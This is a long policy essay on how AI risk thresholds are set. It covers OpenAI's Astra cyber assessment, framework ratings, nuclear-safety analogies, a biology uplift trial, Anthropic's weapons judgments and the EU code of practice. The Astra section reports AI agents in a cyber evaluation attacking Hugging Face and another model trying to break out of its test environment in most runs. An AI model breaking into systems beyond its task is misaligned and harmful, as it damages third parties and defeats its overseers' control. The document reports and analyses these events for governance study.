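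There is also a dispute over who was left to make such judgments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

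OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In August it paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and held back its largest planned training run. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It restarted the large run on August 28, designated Astra as Critical four days later, and released the model on September 3.

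OpenAI slowed down but did not halt all development. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under the stricter controls during the assessment. This can be consistent with the 2025 rule, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the Critical safeguards. But OpenAI decides what those safeguards are, and therefore when the halt ends. In 2025 it also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18 it was still promising an update, and the September announcement linked to the 2025 version.

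OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring have to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also built a test based on the July attack, with very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of runs, while Astra never did. A small group of testers got access to the most advanced cyber abilities first.

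Outsiders could read the threshold, the headline results and the system card, which lists amendments dated September 22 and 29 (OpenAI, 2026). They could not rerun the private benchmark or examine the two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting privately to the software's maintainers. Keeping the flaws secret is reasonable until someone fixes them, but it meant most people had to take the decisive evidence on trust. In August, OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, which helps the agencies more than the public.

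OpenAI warned that the new safeguards could also mistakenly block ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users might be able to review a blocked action, while a task running through the programming interface would stop. That review would let users contest a single interruption, but not the limit that caused it.

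The strongest outside objection was a lawsuit over the July attack, not the Astra decision. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI as a "public nuisance", alleging that it had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not tested the allegations.

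### A rating of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Best practice combined | Median company |
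|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks because they concentrate on a fixed list, such as weapons and cyberattack. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state what likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, but companies mostly offered words like "severe". OpenAI's framework defines severe harm but not what chance of it the company will accept. Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. OpenAI's promise to halt was firmer, but the Astra case shows that even a firm promise can leave a company with a lot of discretion.

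The scores rate written frameworks, so a careful company with a thin framework would score badly. They also depend on criteria that SaferAI staff helped to write, which means specialists helped set the standard as well as apply it to other specialists' work. Only one of the 65 criteria concerns consulting the public or regulators, so a company could raise its total considerably without giving outsiders a say.

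NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks cover discrimination, which is evidence against the claim that such documents inevitably omit it. But Cohere's ranked last, and a company can include the harms that critics care about while committing itself to very little. Adding discrimination to the other frameworks would not achieve much if their commitments stayed vague.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

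Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a more basic objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that a society must decide how much risk it will accept before anyone can call a system safe, and that nobody has done this for AI. Instead, they say, AI companies and safety organisations have set their own limits, justifying them with an arms race against China and speculative threats to human existence. They call the result "safety revisionism" and cite "safety case" and "red-teaming" among the terms whose meanings have been loosened.

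Khlaaf and Myers West's model of how to set thresholds properly is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure a risk and others should decide whether to accept it. He also distinguished the risk to each individual from the risk of an event that kills many people at once. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he believed that autocratic and military organisations give too much weight to the risk of mass deaths, while democracies use a mixture of the two.

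This is awkward for the frameworks. OpenAI's bar of thousands of casualties measures only the second kind of risk, so a very high risk to one person, or to a few hundred, cannot trigger a threshold. A nuclear safety goal can start from one person. Starr proposed that nuclear power should at worst cause one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, which he thought similar to the risks of everyday life, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote also converts the lower figure to 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times too many.)

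Starr's figures also limit the harm itself, whatever the reactor is like, while a capability threshold describes only what a model can do. To estimate how much harm a capability would lead to, a company has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards would fail, and how much damage would follow. OpenAI makes that estimate when it decides that the risk is "sufficiently" small, but without a number nobody can compare it with the risk of driving or of living near a reactor.

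Some of the evidence supports the charge. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI may have made progress by then, but a reader who knows the term from nuclear engineering could easily assume that its safety cases were equally rigorous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which is much less hostile to the industry, also finds that new safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it.

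The claim that companies have replaced accepted limits with weaker ones is less convincing. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, where older standards for acceptable risk exist and a contractor could quietly fall short of them. No older limit existed for a general-purpose model that someone might use to hack a bank. They also argue that AI safety advocates are helping to speed up adoption, but the Astra delays are evidence against that, at least in this case.

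### How the nuclear limits came about

Khlaaf and Myers West claim that Americans set safety limits largely through "broad democratic deliberations" among elected representatives, regulators and experts. Their main example does not support this well. Starr's figures were the recommendation of one engineer who had worked on commercialising nuclear power. He based the upper limit on risks that people already accepted in daily life, so he could infer the public's view from behaviour without asking anyone. By his own account of the technologist's role, he had also gone further than measuring.

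Even with these numbers, somebody still had to choose a level of risk between the upper limit and the design target. In a country of 340 million people, the upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year if everyone were exposed to that level of risk, and the design target would allow three or four.

The official American limits came later and involved more people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. One of them is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that an average person living nearby already faces. The commission had published drafts and invited comments, but appointed commissioners made the decision, and the country had been generating nuclear power for almost thirty years by then. Checking a plant against the goal also remains specialist work, for the reason Weinberg gave.

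The public therefore had a smaller and later role in nuclear safety than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, though still a larger one than in capability thresholds. People could read a draft of the nuclear limit and comment on it before it took effect, and the body that adopted it did not sell reactors. Both would be modest things to ask for in AI, and neither requires the public to set the number.

### The companies' case

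The companies' case for capability thresholds starts from the specialists' point that nobody can wait for harm to occur before assessing the risk. Engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from long records of how pumps and valves perform, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted attacks on power grids. Testers can measure capability in advance, as OpenAI did with Astra before releasing it.

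A reactor also has one purpose and one location. Safety engineers usually begin by defining what a system is for. Ziosi and colleagues identify this as an open problem for general-purpose AI, because its uses depend on who is prompting it and which tools it can reach. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that a model should be kept out of critical infrastructure until someone defines its use. That is a good rule for buyers such as armies and hospitals, but it does not help with criminals, who won't seek approval.

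The companies also had no existing limit to follow. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge this, but they see it as a reason for public deliberation, while the companies see it as a reason for having acted. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to set safety and security requirements for developers and to strengthen the public bodies that test models. A company can gain from rules modelled on its own practice, but one trying to keep the decision to itself would be unlikely to make this request.

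But testing capabilities in advance can itself cause harm, even though it is usually justified as a way to find dangers before anyone gets hurt. In July, agents taking part in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to see the full extent of what they could do. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

The companies can also argue that the field is young, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. Their table suggests that this excuse is plausible for risk analysis but not for governance. The best practices combined reach only 39% for analysing risk, but they reach 75% for governance, where the median company scores 20% and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks and airlines already know how to appoint a risk officer, bring in auditors and specify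 who holds a veto.

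## Testing for help with biological weapons

Specialists have the strongest claim to authority over AI risk when the danger is a biological weapon. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for these weapons depend on uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with a model than without it. Because uplift is a comparison, testers can't measure it just by quizzing the model. A correct answer about viruses gives no uplift if the same answer is on Wikipedia, and it may give none if the reader lacks the skill to act on it. Testers have to know which steps people fail at in practice, and they mostly learn that by working in a laboratory.

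Biologists also catch mistakes that other people miss. Anthropic (2026) reports that expert testers of Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, found scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. A panel of laypeople would probably have overrated the model.

Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. Governments share some of what they know about past weapons programmes and failed attacks only with people who hold a security clearance. A tester without clearance can judge whether a model's advice is scientifically sound, but may not know whether it solves a problem that stopped an earlier attempt. Companies also withhold some results to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic published its August risk report with redactions.

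### A trial with 153 beginners

Until recently, most tests of biological uplift used written work rather than laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Based on this and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift from Claude Opus 4, and released the model under stricter protections called ASL-3.

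Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with the practical work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

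Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff gave the participants safety training but no instruction in biology. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

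The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and it succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong's team tracked.

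Because so few people finished, the team pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI help multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent both with AI somewhat reducing beginners' chance of success and with AI more than doubling it. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI provides at least some benefit.

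Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. That would explain why models that beat experts on written biology tests gave beginners so little help in the laboratory.

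### How the forecasts fared

Hong's team had to predict the success rates to decide how many people to recruit. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events, forecast the results for the core tasks.

| Success at the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
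| Experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double a beginner's chances, and they thought the work was easier than it turned out to be. But beginners managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor, much more often than the team had anticipated.

The trial is stronger evidence against the success rates that forecasters predicted than against the doubling they predicted. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the core tasks, the pooled model gives a ratio of 1.32 with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which just includes the forecasters' 2.25. They may have been right about the ratio and wrong about how hard virology is, although the estimate makes this unlikely.

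The trial also doesn't show the worst case, as Hong and colleagues warn. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. But most participants had little experience getting good answers from a model, and the models are now more than a year old. The trial didn't test how much AI would help a trained biologist.

This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to leave the matter to expert opinion, because the experts' forecasts were poor. But other specialists discovered this, and a public hearing would not have, because the experiment needed a safe laboratory, an ethics board and people who could tell a successful sample from a failed one.

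### How much evidence is enough

The trial gives a regulator a rough probability that models like these are dangerous, but the regulator still has to decide how high that probability must be to justify restrictions.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments in their scientific work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and the evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

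Richard Jeffrey replied a few years later that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others, which is roughly what many people want from AI evaluators. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the evidence supports that number.

Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, added that such judgments begin long before the final conclusion. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours, so the count depended on how they treated borderline cases. Hong's team faced a similar choice after their trial ended, when they relaxed the criterion for success at producing the virus. They made the change before the analysts knew who was in which group, and they published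 it.

Whether to restrict or release a model depends partly on the losses from each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the loss from restricting a harmless model, and M the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Suppose that restricting a dangerous model or releasing a harmless one causes no loss.

| | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | C | 0 |
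| Release | 0 | M |

Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Releasing has an expected cost of p × M. Restricting is therefore the cheaper choice when p × M > (1 − p) × C. Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (C + M) > C, so the regulator should restrict the model when

p > C / (C + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 50%, and it falls as M grows relative to C.

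To apply this to the trial, let "dangerous" mean that a model at least doubles a beginner's chance of success at a typical task. Hong and colleagues do not report the probability of that, but a log-normal curve with the same interval as theirs puts it at about 13%. (The same curve puts the probability of any benefit at 85%, close to their 85.5%.)

Two officials could agree about everything that happened in the laboratory, accept the 13%, and still make different decisions. The first thinks that releasing a dangerous model is four times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Her bar for restriction is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so she releases the model. The second thinks it is nineteen times as bad, so his bar is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and he restricts it. A better trial could end their dispute, but only by moving the probability below 5% or above 20%.

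The definition of "dangerous" matters just as much. If any benefit at all counted as dangerous, the probability would be 85.5% and both officials would restrict the model. A biologist can explain what a doubling would mean in practice, but choosing a doubling as the threshold is partly a value judgment.

The rule is simpler than any real decision. Restrictions don't stop all misuse, and they burden legitimate users even when the model is dangerous, which slightly raises the threshold for restricting a model. The rule also gives silly answers when M is very large. If M is the end of civilisation, the threshold drops almost to zero, and the regulator would restrict every model whatever the trial's result.

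People can also demand very strong evidence without admitting it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Waiting for that evidence makes sense only if a needless rule would do great harm or a missed danger would do fairly little, and it is hard to believe that missing a mass-casualty danger would do little harm. The paper argues that governments with too high a standard of evidence will systematically neglect some risks, and that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used similar language to delay regulation. It recommends that governments begin with rules that produce evidence.

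### CB-1 and CB-2 in Claude Opus 5.5

In its September 22, 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons (CB-1) but not able to replace the experts needed for new ones (CB-2).

Anthropic does not claim to know that its models have crossed the CB-1 threshold. It wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold. It still treated both models as having the capability and added filters that block dangerous requests in real time. This matches the rule for cases where a missed danger is much worse than a needless block. It also fits the Hong trial, in which some uplift was likely but far from proven.

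At CB-2, Anthropic resolved its doubts the other way, judging in June that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

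Opus 5.5 then performed similarly to Mythos 5.1. Expert red-teamers found that it struggled to come up with new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on papers' abstracts. Anthropic concluded from these weaknesses, and from the errors that non-experts missed, that the model could not replace scarce experts.

A new weapon could presumably do more damage than a known one, since nobody would have prepared a defence against it. That makes M larger and should lower the bar. If Anthropic had reasoned about CB-2 as it did about CB-1, its own doubts might have been enough for it to treat Mythos 5 as having crossed the CB-2 threshold.

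A defender of Anthropic has two decent answers. One is that C is probably larger too, because filters strict enough to hinder an expert attacker would also hinder many expert biologists. The other is that Anthropic acted on its doubts without changing the verdict. It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models. These safeguards limit access to dual-use research, meaning work that could do good or harm. Anthropic gave the weaker Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 only the narrower filters it had used for Claude Opus 5. An outsider can therefore learn more about how worried Anthropic is from the filters than from the CB-2 verdict.

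However, the reasons for the filters can be hard to follow. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, noted that Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology than Mythos 5, and asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort on checking its own work and misjudged the scope of its tasks. Those may be real weaknesses, but outsiders can't easily check them because they come from experts' impressions of the model at work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 verdict from public evidence, also points to how much the verdict depends on evaluations that people have to run.

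In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Organisations can apply to a verification programme if the Opus 5.5 safeguards impede their research (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*).

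Verification is a sensible way to lower C, because the filters stay on for everyone else. Anthropic decides who qualifies, though, so a biologist whose project is blocked can ask for an exemption but has no recognised right to contest the limit.

### Setting the costs without the details

Critics of specialist control can reply that the public could set C and M without seeing anything hazardous. A person doesn't need to know how to make a virus to have a view on how much delay to medical research is worth accepting for a given reduction in the chance of an outbreak. Lay citizens in Cambridge, Massachusetts, weighed the hazards of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.

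The usual order of risk management would also allow this division of work. Ziosi and colleagues explain that organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they analyse the risk. A public body could fix the cost ratio first, and cleared specialists could then test the model and report whether the probability exceeds the threshold.

This reply is mostly right. It implies that secrecy is a good reason to keep people from seeing test questions, transcripts and descriptions of what a model got right, but a poor reason to keep them out of a decision about how cautious to be.

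The reply treats M as purely a value judgment, but M also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how far an outbreak would spread. The public can decide how bad a given number of deaths is compared with a given amount of lost research, but it needs intelligence analysts and epidemiologists to estimate the number of deaths.

That strengthens the objection that secrecy prevents informed judgment. If the specialists' estimates rest on secret reasons, the public is choosing a cost ratio for numbers it cannot check. The experts' forecasts for the Hong trial were wrong, and had the team kept the results secret, citizens who relied on those forecasts would still think that AI more than doubles a beginner's chances in the laboratory.

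Hong and colleagues published their method, results and planning mistakes, so a study of a dangerous subject doesn't always have to be secret. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the ethical risks and authorised publication. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded, had a representative on that board. The funders had no authority over how the team designed or ran the trial, and there is no sign that they held anything back, but an industry body was represented in the decision about what to publish.

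Companies are less open about their own tests. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google, and to a lesser extent Anthropic, would describe a test, say they had learned a lot from it and then not give the results. Anthropic calls the remaining catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 in this area "low but not negligible". That could mean Anthropic thinks serious misuse is unlikely, or that it is fairly likely but would do limited damage. Anthropic could publish a range for the probability and another for the damage without revealing anything about how to make a weapon. A reviewer with clearance who answers to a legislature could check the reasoning behind the ranges.

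Estimating C requires no security clearance. The biologists whose requests the filters block know the most about it, and they are an affected public with evidence that weapons experts lack. The 85% cut in blocks, for example, measures how much less often the filters interrupted someone, but only these biologists can explain what the interrupted work was worth.

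## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union tried a more open method than Anthropic's for deciding which AI risks matter. Between September 2024 and July 2025, about a thousand participants commented on a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. A main dispute was whether a company with a very capable model should have to check it for discrimination.

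### What the code is for

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are as capable as the most advanced models and could cause harm across the EU. The law presumes a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

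The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Companies that refuse, as Meta did, still have to satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

The Act's preamble takes a broad view of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* includes weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, as well as harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties, so the code still had to turn these risks into a working list.

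The European Commission's *Recital 116* gives that job to the code. Under the recital, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could invite all the model providers to "participate" and could "consult" civil society groups "where appropriate". This wording favored the companies before drafting began.

### A thousand commenters and thirteen drafters

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups and write the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, chaired the group on reducing risks. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment, which was responsible for the list of risks. Marta Ziosi, one of his vice-chairs, later led the 2026 paper on open problems in frontier AI risk management.

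The process began online on September 30, 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The AI Office had also collected almost 430 submissions in a public consultation. The chairs wrote a draft, discussed it with the working groups, took written comments, then wrote the next draft.

In the first round, the Commission published the draft on November 14, the working groups started meeting on November 18, and written comments were due by noon on November 28. Despite the short deadline, the chairs received 354 comments, according to the Commission. In the meetings, participants could speak, question the chairs and answer polls. The chairs wrote the poll questions and decided which comments to act on.

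Two weeks is harder on a small charity than on a company with a legal department, but the bigger inequality was in access. Model providers attended the same meetings as everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission justified this on the grounds that providers are the code's main addressees. That is a good reason to ask companies whether a rule is workable, but a weaker one for giving them extra time with the people deciding which harms the code should cover, because on that question providers have no special knowledge of what the public is owed.

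In March 2025 the European Commission (2025) offered further workshops to providers and national governments, and the chairs also planned to invite civil society groups. By the end of the process, leading American companies had held bilateral meetings and seen the latest version of the text when others had not, according to the Tech Policy Press commentary *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

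Opponents of the code had the opposite complaint. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warned of overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous rules. Most of the chairs were academics and a few came from policy institutes, so the description is exaggerated. Still, it suggests that companies did not feel in control of the drafting, even with their extra meetings.

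### How discrimination left the required list

The first draft listed six main risks: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, complained that discrimination came last and that the chairs had treated it narrowly, although researchers had already found bias in existing models (CDT, 2024). The draft also left out invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content.

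| Text | Date | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | On the main list |
| Second draft | December 2024 | On the main list, if illegal and large in scale |
| Third draft | March 2025 | On an optional list |
| Final code | July 2025 | Outside the four required risks, but part of a wider search for risks |

Industry had strongly criticised the second draft of the code. In a confidential paper, Meta called it "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting with the German organisation LobbyControl, using interviews and lobbying papers. The two groups concluded that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules, Euronews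 (2025) reported.

The evidence that lobbying made the code lighter is stronger than the evidence that it removed the obligations on discrimination in particular. The timing fits both claims, since the companies complained and the next draft had lighter requirements. But Meta's quoted complaint was about the draft as a whole. A company that wants fewer obligations does not necessarily care which ones are dropped, and some companies already test for bias.

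According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer does not know about, so the companies that build products on it should answer for uses that infringe human rights. This works well for a hiring tool, where the supplier chooses the data and can check the results, but less well when the bias is in the model itself, because hundreds of suppliers would each have to discover a flaw that the developer could have found once.

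The risk of cyberattack also depends on what users do with a model, yet it stayed on the list. The drafters could fairly answer that the law can make an employer carry out an impact assessment, but a criminal would ignore the requirement. The Act requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, although in November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for these assessments.

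The other reason was legal. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticises the chairs for apparently taking this to mean that the advanced capability must cause the harm. On that reading, help with weapons qualifies because it grows as models improve, but bias may not, because small and old models are biased too. OpenAI's "net new" criterion excludes existing harms in much the same way.

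The dispute therefore depends on whether a harm can be systemic because a model reaches many people. Recital 110 supports the critics, since it links systemic risk to "model reach" as well as capabilities and lists a model's fairness among the factors that influence that risk. A slightly biased model that screens applicants for thousands of employers can do more damage than a very biased one that nobody uses. The chairs' reading is defensible on the definition alone, but it makes the recital's mention of discrimination hard to explain.

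Company frameworks probably mattered as well. The notes to a civil society letter published by CDT (2025) link to an Anthropic document as one of the frameworks cited in the explainer that the chairs published with the third draft. Citing a company's policy doesn't mean copying it, and the Act itself names weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Still, this is some of the more direct evidence for the critics' claim that developers' own categories become everyone's categories.

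### Who objected and what they got

The most influential objectors were probably the politicians who had negotiated the Act. In March 2025, seven members of the European Parliament signed the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology. All seven had led work on the Act for the Parliament or their party group, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The minister who had negotiated for the national governments also signed, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'*. The signatories objected that the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary" and insisted that they had never intended this.

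Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, called the new text a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", according to Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers also worried that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration, which regards the Act as hostile to American business. Legislators' later statements about their intentions don't settle what a law means, but these critics had agreed the Act's wording and came from both institutions that adopted it.

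Civil society groups made a scientific argument as well as a legal one. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) cites the international report on AI safety, an expert review that Bengio also chaired. That report treated scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations as established harms of general-purpose AI, and noted new evidence of subtler bias. The groups were asking the chairs to reflect a wider range of specialists' existing findings in the code, not to overrule the specialists.

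Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process on April 2, 2025, while drafting was still under way. It complained of missing safeguards for the right to information and of the industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. It was most worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation.

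Writers and musicians worried instead that the third draft's vocabulary rarely committed companies to anything. CEATL, EFJ and EWC, three federations representing more than 550,000 writers, translators and journalists, raised this with the Commission in *Not fit for purpose* (2025). For example, that draft only "encourages" companies to publish a copyright policy, which the earlier text had required, according to Music Business Worldwide's *EU Code of Practice*. The final code requires signatories to name a contact person for rights-holders and accept their complaints, which gives writers a limited way to object when they think a company has broken its commitments.

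Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They also claimed that the Commission had failed to respond to these concerns (Table.Media, 2025, *GPAI Code of Conduct*). The complaint did not concern the thirteen experts.

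The chairs responded to criticism mostly with procedural steps. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they promised to make the process as transparent and accessible as they could, admitted that the text needed more time, and asked for written comments by March 30. Industry groups were also dissatisfied. Twelve digital associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" because they found the reporting duties too heavy, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

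### What every signatory must assess

The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025. Every company that signs the safety and security chapter must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattack
- harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale or targeted distortion of what people believe or do

OpenAI signed the code, which was written through a public process and includes persuasion in its list of risks. The company had removed persuasion from its own framework three months earlier.

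Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that they have to compile a list from broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. Gilbert + Tobin describe this as an attempt to "split the difference". A company must consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk of its model but may conclude that it isn't. One factor it must weigh is whether the risk increases with the model's capabilities, so the chairs' narrow reading still partly applies at this step. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also covers only models, not the systems built from them, such as hiring tools or benefits systems, where people often first notice discrimination.

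IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* includes a statement by Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament who had led its work on the Act. He claimed to have secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the code. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that he and his Irish colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the code as a "compromise".

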